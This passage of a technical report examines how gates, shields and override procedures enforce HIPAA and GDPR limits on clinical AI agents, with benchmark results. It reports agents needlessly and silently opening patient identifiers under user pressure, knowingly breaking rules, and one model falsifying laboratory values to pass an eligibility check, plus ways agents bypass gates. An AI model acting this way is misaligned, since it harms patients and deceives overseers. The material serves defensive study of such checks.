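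One remedy is to rank the tests. If no action passes all of them, the gate drops the lowest-ranked test, then the next lowest, until an action passes. Hublet and colleagues address a similar conflict, which arises when a person requests data that combine their own information with someone else's. They rank consent above access, so the requester sees only what the other person's consent allows.

Ranking the rules makes the lower-ranked one less "hard", because a higher-ranked rule can override it, although convenience and clinical benefit still cannot. The ranking also needs a basis, and the law often doesn't provide one. Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, a person's right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, which calls for judgement in each case. A fixed ranking doesn't allow for that judgement, since it gives the same answer whether the daughter would be mildly embarrassed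 or in danger.

Engineers often do better to look for an exception that the encoding has missed. HIPAA lets a clinic withhold information that someone other than a health care provider gave in confidence, if releasing it would probably reveal the source (§ 164.524(a)(2)(v)). Once engineers add this exception and give the agent a way to release part of a record, sending everything except the daughter's note passes both tests.

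Other conflicts have no such exception. A US court might order a hospital group to hand over records held in Germany, but under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order generally has no effect unless an international agreement supports it. The group's lawyers may find another legal basis for the transfer or persuade the court to narrow its order. If an engineer simply ranks one law above the other, the hospital will still break one of them, so the gate should pass the case to those lawyers well before the court's deadline.

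## How does constrained clinical decision support choose, and what does blocking cost patients?

After a gate removes the forbidden actions, the system still has to choose among the rest. Decision support software may have several acceptable drugs to recommend, and a referral agent has to decide which document to open next. The most developed theory of choosing well under constraints comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to medical treatment for about a decade.

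### A limit that holds on average

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. It is the planning model described earlier for judging an action's purpose, with costs added. If the history *h* serves as the state, the program looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(h_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(h_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

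Here *r* is the benefit of an action, $c_i$ is a cost, $d_i$ is the limit on that cost, and γ gives less weight to later steps. A cost can be anything a designer can count, such as an unlawful disclosure or a dangerous blood pressure.

Programs often solve this problem with a learned penalty. They apply the penalty λ described earlier and adjust its size during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

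where *C* is the cost the policy has recently incurred and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls when the policy has room to spare. No action ever becomes unavailable.

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field, Zhao (2026) warns that limits on expected cost may not be enough when violations are rare but severe. Zhao adds that designers should not represent hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the program can still violate an exclusion if other rewards outweigh the penalty.

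### Limits that hold at every step

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that never take an unsafe action, even during training. All of them need a function that verifies an action before the system carries it out. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one, so the verified actions form a subset of the safe ones:

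$$A_{\text{verified}}(h) \subseteq A_{\text{safe}}(h)$$

These methods rule out false allows by tolerating false denies, so some over-blocking is expected even when they work as designed.

The methods differ in how they handle actions that fail verification. Masking removes them before the system chooses. Replacement lets the system choose any action, then substitutes a verified one if the choice fails. The substitute can be random or a fixed fallback, but only the fallback makes sense in a hospital. Projection substitutes the verified action closest to the one the system chose.

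Projection requires a measure of how close two actions are. Krasowski and colleagues note that this measure may not exist when the actions are separate options rather than points on a scale. For example, emailing an insurer has no obvious closest lawful alternative. Reading records does have one, because the gate can return only the requested fields that are on the approved list. It should tell the agent which fields it left out. Otherwise the agent may report that the chart mentions no heart surgery when it never saw the surgical notes.

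A component that masks or corrects actions in this way is often called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed how to build one automatically from a specification in temporal logic, the kind of language used for the GDPR formulas above. The shield works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the algorithm's inputs and outputs. Its main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

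Some shields allow a little risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program calculates the risk of every action in every state of a small simulated world, such as a slippery path beside lava, and blocks the actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is above zero, the agent can still fall into the lava.

| Method | Guarantee | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
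| Learned penalty | Average cost usually settles near the limit; no formal guarantee for any single step | Enough training, and patients who resemble those in the data |
| Shield with a risk threshold | The calculated risk of each allowed action stays below the threshold | The model's probabilities are right |
| Masking | The system never takes an action that fails a test, even in training | The tests never approve a forbidden action, and at least one action passes |
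| Replacement or projection | The same as masking | The same, and a suitable substitute exists |

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement had the highest average reward. That ranking may not hold in hospitals, where a substitute treatment can be much worse than none.

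### One decision, worked through

Suppose the referral agent can read the whole chart, read the medication list or do nothing. These actions have benefits of 10, 8 and 2, and the clinic forbids the first. Doing nothing has some benefit because a person can still prepare the referral by hand.

If the directory wrongly lists the doctor supervising the agent as a billing clerk, reading the list fails a role test, and reading the chart fails two tests.

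| Method | Whole chart | Medication list | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | Whole chart |
| Penalty of 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | Medication list |
| Masking | Unavailable | 8 | 2 | Medication list |
| Penalty of 3, wrong role | 4 | 5 | 2 | Medication list |
| Penalty of 7, wrong role | −4 | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| Masking, wrong role | Unavailable | Unavailable | 2 | Nothing |

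With correct records, any penalty above 2 gives the same result as masking, because 2 is the difference in benefit between the chart and the list. Only masking would still block the chart if its benefit were 10,000.

The comparison reverses when the role is wrong. With a penalty of 3, the agent still picks the medication list, which the clinic wants, while masking stops it from doing anything useful. Soft constraints have an advantage here because a large benefit can outweigh a wrong test. But the program can't distinguish a wrong test from a correct one, so at the same penalty a large benefit can also outweigh a correct test. Raising the penalty to 7 removes both this danger and the advantage.

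A limit on average cost gives a different answer again. If the clinic allows an average of 0.1 violations per referral, the best policy reads the whole chart in 10% of referrals and the medication list in the other 90%. Its average benefit is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$$

which is 0.2 better than masking. A learned penalty ends up hovering around 2. Just below 2 the program opens charts and the penalty rises, and just above 2 it stops and the penalty falls. Which patients have their charts opened depends on chance or on the timing of these adjustments, and nothing about those patients justifies it.

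Averages hide false denies in the same way. If 1% of roles are wrong, masking's benefit falls from 8 to 2 for one referral in a hundred, but the average falls only to 7.94. If the missing medication list matters, all of the harm falls on that patient.

### What clinical studies have tested

Most clinical studies of constrained learning use past records or simulated patients. In the literature Zhao reviewed, researchers mostly developed and scored policies on historical data, which is not evidence that the policies would improve care.

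Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, trained a policy to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records from three databases of intensive-care patients. They modelled one decision every four hours over the first three days. The policy earned +1 if a patient survived and −1 if the patient died in hospital. Its scores in the three databases, estimated from the records, were 0.679, 0.634 and 0.604, against 0.528, 0.521 and 0.534 for the clinicians' own decisions.

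These scores reflect only survival. Breaking a treatment guideline or privacy rule would lower them only if it made a patient more likely to die, so a high score is not evidence that a policy respects any other limit.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) places a hard limit on a policy that decides each day whether to recommend loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid, for breathless patients. The policy had to avoid choices that clinicians were unlikely to make in similar cases, because the records contain little evidence about how those choices turn out. The researchers used 36,570 past hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, training the policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and testing it on those from 2019.

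The policy sorted patients into 60 states. It left the decision to the clinician in 36, where the choice seemed to matter little. Its recommendation matched what most clinicians chose in 22 states and clearly differed in two. For patients who passed through those two states, the researchers estimated that following the policy would have cut mortality from 3.8% to 2.2% (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points). No patient was treated on the policy's advice, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain some of the estimated reduction.

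*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support via Digital Twin* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes the closest design to a legal gate. Before the system applies any treatment, written rules check vital signs, doses and conflicts with other drugs. If a check fails, the system uses a conservative treatment instead, and if oxygen is critically low, it also sends a question to an expert. The researchers tested the system on 10,000 synthetic patients with five possible treatments.

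Their settings show how easily such rules can block too much. The permitted range for blood glucose is 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated patients' starting values are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so about a third of patients start outside the range. If the gate applies the range to the current reading, it rejects every treatment for those patients, including the glucose-lowering drug that those with high readings need. A good rule would block a drug only if it is dangerous at that reading.

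A mask also blocks only the actions its rules cover. In *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations*, the mask removes actions that are infeasible for the simulated case. The trained policy avoided more than 96% of harmful actions but still took some, and it chose 75% of the clinically indicated actions.

### Which properties carry over to legal rules

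The constraints in these studies are clinical, but the main property of masking doesn't depend on what the rule is about. An action outside the permitted set stays excluded however large its estimated benefit, whether the rule concerns potassium or psychotherapy notes.

Legal rules are in one respect easier to enforce than many clinical constraints, which depend on what will happen to the patient's body. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, bases its safety cost mainly on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Doctors can't directly set a patient's lactate level, so a program needs a model of the body to predict which treatments will keep it low. The gate needs no such model to decide whether the agent may open a file, because it can look up the file, the role and the authorisation.

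Limits learned from past behaviour work badly as legal and privacy constraints. The diuretics policy used clinicians' usual practice as a guide to what is safe to recommend, which is sensible when the danger is a lack of evidence. But if a hospital's staff habitually open whole charts when they need one page, a gate trained on their access logs will allow the agent to do the same.

A legal rule also should not loosen merely because the patient is doing badly. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Altitude for managing chronic disease, tested on simulated patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. The actions available to the system depend partly on whether clinicians are able and willing to carry them out. When a patient stops improving, the design relaxes this limit so that the system can do more outreach and scheduling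 on its own. That is reasonable for a limit based on staff capacity, but privacy law allows exceptions only under conditions set out in the law itself.

### Constraining advice and constraining care

When a gate blocks an agent from ordering a drug, the order doesn't go through. If the gate only removes the drug from a list of recommendations, the doctor can still prescribe it, so the effect depends on whether the doctor notices that it's missing.

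*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this problem. Under a US statute, software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heartbeat trace. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

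The FDA discusses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. A mask that removes an option without notifying the doctor can cause the second error. If the gate has hidden the medication list, the software may fail to warn that a new drug interacts with the patient's antidepressant, and the doctor may assume the drug is safe because no warning appeared.

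The guidance recommends that software show the professional what is unknown, including missing input data. A gate should therefore report a blocked read to the doctor as well as to the agent. A message such as "medication list unavailable" discloses very little and lets the doctor open the list directly.

Masking can also change how the FDA treats a product. The agency generally expects this kind of software to offer options and to support the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), since the January revision the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. If a gate removes two of a tool's three drug options because the agent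 could not read the allergy record, the drug that remains may not be the only clinically appropriate one, so the developer should not assume that this policy covers the tool.

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions more strictly. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from routine data can fall under the lenient policy, but software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA reasons that a professional with little time is unlikely to review the basis for the advice. Such a professional is also unlikely to notice what a gate has left out.

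### What the law allows in an emergency

Suppose the patient awaiting the cardiology referral collapses and arrives unconscious at the hospital's emergency department. The emergency doctor is not on the patient's care team and so fails the ordinary role test, and the gate hides the medication list. The patient may die because access is blocked, and both HIPAA and the GDPR have provisions for such emergencies.

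HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic PHI during an emergency (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). They cannot substitute another measure, as they may for "addressable" requirements such as encryption. A gate with no emergency route would therefore put the hospital in breach. The Privacy Rule similarly lets a hospital use information it has agreed to restrict at a patient's request when the patient needs it for emergency treatment (§ 164.522(a)(1)(iii)).

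Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR permits processing personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests. For health data, Article 9(2)(c) adds that the patient must be physically or legally incapable of giving consent. Hospitals rarely need these provisions for their own patients because Article 9(2)(h) covers care. They matter more when the information comes from someone outside health care, such as an employer who knows about an employee's epilepsy. The European Health Data Space regulation also lets health professionals obtain patient-restricted data when it is needed to protect vital interests.

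A gate can't detect an emergency directly, so it has to rely on a clinician to declare that the situation is urgent. Admission to the emergency department is a useful sign, but many people there have minor injuries such as sprained ankles, and patients also collapse on ordinary wards.

### How often people break the glass

Hospitals call this kind of override "break the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual form, in which a clinician can override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a justification, and the system automatically records the override for later review.

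Overrides can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, which undermined the main safeguard.

A later assessment by Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), found that some organisations do not know when staff use an override. The assessment, *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, covers 300 general practices and pharmacies, which the regulator chose because central logs showed that each had used the national health record's override, called emergency access, in 2022. Of those that responded, 65% said that no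 such access had occurred. Only 28% kept their own record of each override, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs.

For more than 63% of respondents, no reason they gave for using the override matched the law's emergency provision. This figure overstates misuse, because it appears to include the 84 respondents who said they did not use the override. Only 5% gave exclusively unauthorised reasons. One of the most common reasons was that the patient had consented, which can make the access lawful but isn't an emergency. In those cases, staff seem to have used the override because it was a convenient way to do something permitted.

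An override can therefore be a sign that the system wrongly denied access. If doctors on one ward break the glass forty times a week for patients they are treating, the care-team list is most likely out of date, and correcting it will reduce overrides more than adding another warning would.

Hospital drug cabinets show the same pattern. They normally release a medicine only after a pharmacist has checked the prescription, but nurses can override this requirement. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of the research, reports that frequent non-urgent overrides bypass the pharmacist's check and endanger patients. Suggested causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows. Remedies include having doctors write prescriptions on time and tying each override to a specific medical reason.

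Hospitals can also reduce overrides by restricting fewer records. Some apply break-the-glass controls to the records of every employee who is also a patient, to discourage colleagues from snooping. The American Medical Association, in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, recommends applying them only to employees who ask, which saves time for the clinicians treating the others. But employees who don't know they can ask get less protection from curious colleagues.

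False denials take up staff time even when nobody is in danger. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the gate wrongly blocks 1% of them, staff have 20 cases to resolve, which at three minutes each is an hour of work every day. Rates measured on real agents vary, but a clinic can do this calculation with its own figures before it installs a gate.

### When withholding data is unlawful

A false deny can create legal risk under US law on information blocking. Although HIPAA permits most disclosures without requiring them, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits practices that are likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it.

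The prohibition applies to health care providers, developers of certified health record software, and networks that exchange health data. Providers violate it only if they know that a practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere. Developers and networks also violate it if they should have known about the interference, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Providers can instead lose some Medicare payments. A company that sells an agent is covered only if it belongs to one of these groups.

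If a cardiologist asks for a genetics report to treat a patient, the gate blocks the request because the report isn't on the clinic's field list for cardiology referrals. HIPAA permits the disclosure and exempts it from the minimum necessary standard, so the clinic can't say that HIPAA required the refusal. One mistaken refusal is unlikely to count as information blocking, because the clinic didn't know that its practice was unreasonable. If cardiologists complain for six months and the clinic leaves the list unchanged, that defence becomes much weaker.

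The exceptions in 45 CFR part 171 protect many legitimate refusals. The privacy exception, for example, covers a refusal when the law requires the patient's authorisation and the clinic does not have it. Another exception covers practices that the clinic reasonably believes will substantially reduce a risk of harm, provided they are no broader than necessary. Psychotherapy notes fall outside the definition of electronic health information, so withholding them can't be information blocking.

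A gate therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Let $R(h)$ be the actions that the law requires the clinic to allow, and $L(h)$ all the actions that it permits. The permitted set has to satisfy

$$R(h) \subseteq A(h) \subseteq L(h)$$

A designer who keeps shrinking $A(h)$ out of caution will eventually break the first condition. When a test is stricter than the law, such as the clinic's rule that messages may go only to recipients named in the referral order, a person needs to be able to approve legitimate requests quickly, since delay can also interfere with access.

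The GDPR has no equivalent rule for exchanges between providers, although it gives patients a right to a copy of their data. Article 32's security requirements include keeping systems available, so a hospital can't defend a gate that regularly locks doctors out by citing data protection alone.

### Is a constraint with an override still hard?

An override seems to turn a hard constraint into a soft one, because an action that fails its test can go ahead if someone thinks the benefit is large enough. Whether it does depends on how the clinic builds the override. Let $e(h,a)$ equal 1 when the history contains a valid emergency declaration covering the action, and 0 otherwise. The test becomes

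$$c'(h,a) = c(h,a)\,\big(1 - e(h,a)\big)$$

This is still a hard constraint, because every action must pass $c'$ and the agent's estimate of benefit doesn't appear in the formula. The declaration, like the patient's signature on an authorisation, is a fact in the history that changes the permitted set. A person weighs the patient's safety against privacy only to decide whether the legal condition for the exception holds.

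The constraint is only as hard as the conditions for a valid declaration. A strict version might require a named clinician who is treating the patient, limit the override to that patient's record, and end it after a few hours. If any employee can instead override any test by typing "needed for care", and nobody reads the entries, the constraint is effectively a small penalty, the ten seconds it takes to type the entry.

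The agent must not be able to make the declaration itself, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for opening almost any record. It may do so without intending to deceive, just because the form requires a reason. The agent can instead tell the emergency doctor that the medication list is locked and offer a button to unlock it. The doctor can then decide in a few seconds, and the log records who made the decision.

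## How well do per-action checks work on language-model agents?

A language model acts by writing a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool. A gate between the model and this software can stop a call without any change to the model.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the referral agent has drafted its summary and wants to send it to the cardiologist. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate for tool-using agents in general. In the clinic, its steps would look like this:

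1. The agent writes a call to the messaging tool, giving the patient, the recipient's address and the attachment. The gate intercepts the call and treats everything in it as unverified.
2. The gate fetches the facts it needs from the clinic's own systems, such as whom the referral order names. If the agent writes that a doctor has approved the message, the gate ignores the claim and looks for the approval in the records.
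3. The gate evaluates the rules against those facts.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.
5. If it allows the call, it records the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the agent. If it blocks the call, it returns the rule that failed and a hint, such as "ask the clinician to confirm the recipient", and the agent can try again.

The rules in step 3 combine much as the HIPAA norms do, with permits *p*, requirements *r* and prohibitions *f*. Sankar and colleagues add a condition about errors:

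$$\text{allow} \iff \Big(\bigvee_i p_i\Big) \land \Big(\bigwedge_j r_j\Big) \land \Big(\bigwedge_k \neg f_k\Big) \land \text{no errors}$$

Without the last condition, "the patient has not objected" could evaluate to true just because the list of objections failed to load. A gate that blocks the action when a check breaks is fail-closed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, chose the opposite for an airline-booking agent, letting the call go ahead if a check crashes. That avoids needless blocks, but in a hospital any software fault in a check could then lead to a disclosure of patient information.

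Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the program's answer matches the logical meaning of the rules for every possible history. The proof covers step 3, but the rest of the guarantee depends, as with any gate, on accurate records and complete mediation. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and a gate checks only those that pass through it. For instance, an agent that can run general shell commands might read the database without calling the record tool.

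Tallam proposes six ways a gate can respond besides allowing or blocking a call: escalate to a person (as in step 4), pause the agent, narrow its permissions, modify the call, defer it until some condition holds, or roll it back. Rolling back a call does little for privacy, since it can't make someone forget a chart they have already read.

### Four places to put the rule

A clinic can write a rule into the agent's instructions, have a second model check each tool call, write the rule as code, or remove the tool.

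Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, compared versions of the first three on medical access control. Their benchmark has 316 questions about intensive-care patients. Each comes from a physician, a nurse or an administrator, and each role may see only certain databases and columns. Of the questions, 162 needed data that the role could not see. GuardAgent itself is a second model that reads the written rules, writes a short program to check the request, and runs it. The percentages reported for GPT-4 correspond to these counts:

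| Where the rule sat | Forbidden requests allowed (of 162) | Permitted requests refused (of 154) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own instructions | 15 | 45 |
| A second model acting as judge | 0 | 8 |
| A program that a second model writes for each request | 4 | 0 |

The instructions did worst on both counts. They also disrupted the agent's ordinary work, and it answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly. The generated program had higher overall accuracy than the judge, 98.7% against 97.5%, but it made four false allows and the judge made none, so a privacy officer might reasonably prefer the judge. With Llama 3.3 in place of GPT-4, however, the judge made five false allows and the program made three.

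These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But the rules in this benchmark are essentially a table of roles and columns, which ordinary database permissions can enforce without a model. Generating a new program for each request adds a chance of error. Several later systems let developers write the rules themselves. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes two of them. In AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent restricts tool calls through programmable privileges.

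Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested rules written as code on MedAgentBench, a simulated health record in which agents look up patients and order medications. The benchmark had no safety policy, so they had language models draft one. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the 57 requirements that applied to the agent. The other 23 included keeping a neutral tone, never making up information, and anything that called for common sense.

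GPT-5 broke at least one code-checkable rule in 23% of ordinary tasks, which were not designed to tempt it, when the policy was only in its instructions. This figure may be somewhat high because Hong and colleagues also counted a violation if the agent could not supply information that a check needed. The rate was 39% when the agent had general-purpose web requests instead of eight specific tools. Narrower tools therefore seem to prevent some violations even without a gate to block them.

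Code checks necessarily reduced the violation rate to zero, because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. Their effect on task completion is more informative: the agent completed 67% of its tasks with the checks and 59% without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns what was wrong and tries again, while an unchecked one finishes with the wrong result.

A more basic problem with written policies is that agents may not read them. *CHI-Bench* (2026) gave agents health care administration tasks and a handbook of policies. Across 6,750 trials, the agents opened an average of 29.3% of the policies a task required. Some agents that read the right policy misapplied it.

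Taking the tool away is the most reliable option, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Lee and colleagues recommend it wherever a clinic can classify tasks in advance. For example, an agent staging a patient's kidney disease doesn't need a tool that returns home addresses. The approach fails for free-text notes, which mix identifiers with clinical information, and for tasks that change halfway through.

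### How often do agents open identifiers they don't need?

Lee and colleagues ran the largest test of leaving a tool available to the model and putting the rule in its instructions. They gave five models three tools, which returned clinical information, laboratory results and direct identifiers such as names, addresses and social security numbers. Each of the 100 synthetic patient records contained invented identifiers that software could recognise in an answer.

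Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers, while the other four required the agent to retrieve one, such as a record number. The researchers also tested four levels of instructions for the agent and seven versions of the user's request. They ran the whole set in five phrasings on three models and once on two others, for a total of 374,000 trials.

An access counted as needless if the agent opened the identifier tool for one of the five clinical tasks. A needless access also counted as silent if no identifier appeared in the answer. The table pools three of the four instruction levels. It omits the level that urged the agent to use every tool, which the researchers tested as a worst case.

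| Model | Trials with needless access | Trials with silent access |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Stricter instructions reduced needless access. Under the strictest, a policy modelled on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, the rate for the first three models fell to between 1.3% and 6.7% of trials. All the remaining silent access occurred when the user pressed the agent to set the policy aside or claimed that someone had already approved the access, and none occurred when the user just asked the clinical question.

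Under that policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' needless accesses were silent, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. For example, a good answer about kidney function need not mention the patient's address, even if the agent looked it up.

The extra access also did not clearly improve the answers. On a four-point scale of completeness, answers from trials with needless access scored from 0.14 points lower to about the same as the others. This comparison was exploratory, and the two models that graded the answers agreed only moderately, so a small benefit remains possible. But the result does not support the idea that agents need to look at everything to answer well.

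In 8% to 30% of needless accesses, depending on the model, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the data were protected but opened them anyway. However, two raters agreed on that category only about half the time, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it made a choice.

Models differ enough to matter when a hospital chooses one. GPT-5.5 opened identifiers needlessly in 20.9% of trials when the instructions urged it to use every tool, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did so under any of the instructions tested. However, under the middle level of privacy instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the identifier lookups that its tasks required. The researchers ran these two models only once each and with different reasoning settings from the others, so they treat the comparison as descriptive. The runs date from May and June 2026, and a hospital would have to repeat the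 test on whatever model it installs.

### What the gates caught

Lee and colleagues then tested three gates on 5,188 requests for identifiers that DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the strictest policy. Of these, 1,356 were needless and 3,832 were necessary.

| Gate | False allows (of 1,356) | False denies (of 3,832) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro checks its own requests | 0.885% (12) | 1.253% (48) |
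| Claude Opus 4.8 checks them | 0% | 0.574% (22) |
| A rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

Even the self-check cut silent access from 3.72% of trials to about 0.02%. A model that made a needless request usually labelled it needless when asked separately whether it was needed.

These figures are an upper bound on performance, as Lee and colleagues state. The researchers had labelled each task according to whether it needed identifiers, and they gave both models the criterion behind those labels. The rule looked up the label itself, so its two zeros are true by definition. In a clinic, requests arrive without labels, and "prepare Mrs Ortiz for Thursday" may or may not require an address. The researchers also tested false denies with only two of the seven versions of the request, and did not let the agent try again after a block.

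*ToolGuardian* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tested logic rules, a simple heuristic and a language model on 20 scenarios, and each classified all 20 correctly, but the researchers had designed the scenarios and the rules together.

Claude Opus 4.8 had no false allows in 1,356 requests, but its true false-allow rate could still be above zero. If errors are independent, a gate with a true rate of 0.22% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

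### How small errors add up

Let *q* be the false-allow rate and *n* the number of improper requests. If errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.885% and *n* = 100, a gate that catches more than 99% of improper requests has about a 59% chance of letting at least one through. At *q* = 0.22%, the chance is still about 20%.

In the study, however, the errors were not independent. All 12 false allows happened under a single kind of pressure from the user. Suppose that 300 of the 1,356 requests came with that pressure. The observed false-allow rate would be 4% among those requests and zero among the rest. At a 4% rate, the probability of at least one false allow in a hundred requests would be 98%. A clinic's risk would then depend mostly on how often its users apply that pressure, which an average over all requests doesn't show. Because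 the errors cluster, asking the same model twice would probably help little.

False denies can make up a large share of blocks even when few proper requests are denied. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests for identifiers, of which 100 are improper. At the rates above, Claude Opus 4.8 would block all 100 improper requests and 57 proper ones, so more than a third of its blocks would be mistakes. With the self-check, more than half would be. The share is high because proper requests outnumber improper ones by 99 to 1, not because either model is inaccurate. A person who has to review every block and finds most of them mistaken will probably start approving the requests without much thought.

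### A target that the honest answer can't meet

A performance target can lead an agent to break a rule even without pressure from a user. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach its target only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Nearly half involve health care or drug research.

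In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its instructions are to follow privacy laws such as HIPAA and to invite only patients who meet the medical criteria. The database holds 55 patients, and the agent can edit their files. Thirty have a laboratory value at or below the cut-off of 10.0, and the other 25 have a value of 10.5. The user says the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day or the trial may be cancelled.

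An honest agent would invite 30 people and report the shortfall. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, decided without any evidence in the records that the 25 high values might be data entry errors, and overwrote them with values between 5.1 and 7.5.

A gate that checked only the invitations would have let this through. Its test, "the laboratory value is at most 10.0", would pass for all 55 patients because the agent had already changed the values. It would be better to constrain the edits. A recruitment agent has no reason to edit laboratory results, so the clinic should not give it a tool that can.

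In a 2026 revision of the benchmark that covers newer models, the rate of serious violations across the 40 scenarios ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models reached 25% or more. Each scenario has one version that demands the result and another that only says how much depends on it. Violations persisted in the second version, and GPT-5.5 broke rules more often there than in the first (25% against 17.5%).

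Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of these violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, seven of the 11 models that had committed any recognised at least 82% of them as unethical. Newer models were not reliably better. The violation rate fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, although only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance.

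The percentages show that a model can know a rule, have it in its instructions and still break it to pursue another goal. They do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work, because the researchers designed every scenario to make cheating tempting, and language models did the scoring without human verification. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should train agents to treat legal and ethical requirements as limits on which strategies are available, rather than as penalties to weigh against reward. Such training aims to build hard constraints into the model, while a gate applies them from outside and does not depend on that training.

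### When the entry is valid and wrong

The most realistic clinical test so far comes from radiologists in Berlin. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six agents use synthetic records to write documentation, such as a note on whether anyone had told the referring doctor about an urgent finding. In about half the cases, one outside document contained a plausible false statement. For example, one transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

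The researchers compared three levels of protection, applied before each write. The first checked only basics such as the agent's permissions. The second added 11 rules, which tested, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The third added a language model that compared each entry with its sources. The researchers counted an error as serious if it could have immediately affected the patient's care.

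| Protection | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a second model | 13.2% |

The rules alone made a small difference that could be due to chance (a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5). The full set of protections reduced serious errors by about a third. A larger checker model, tried with two of the agents, did no better.

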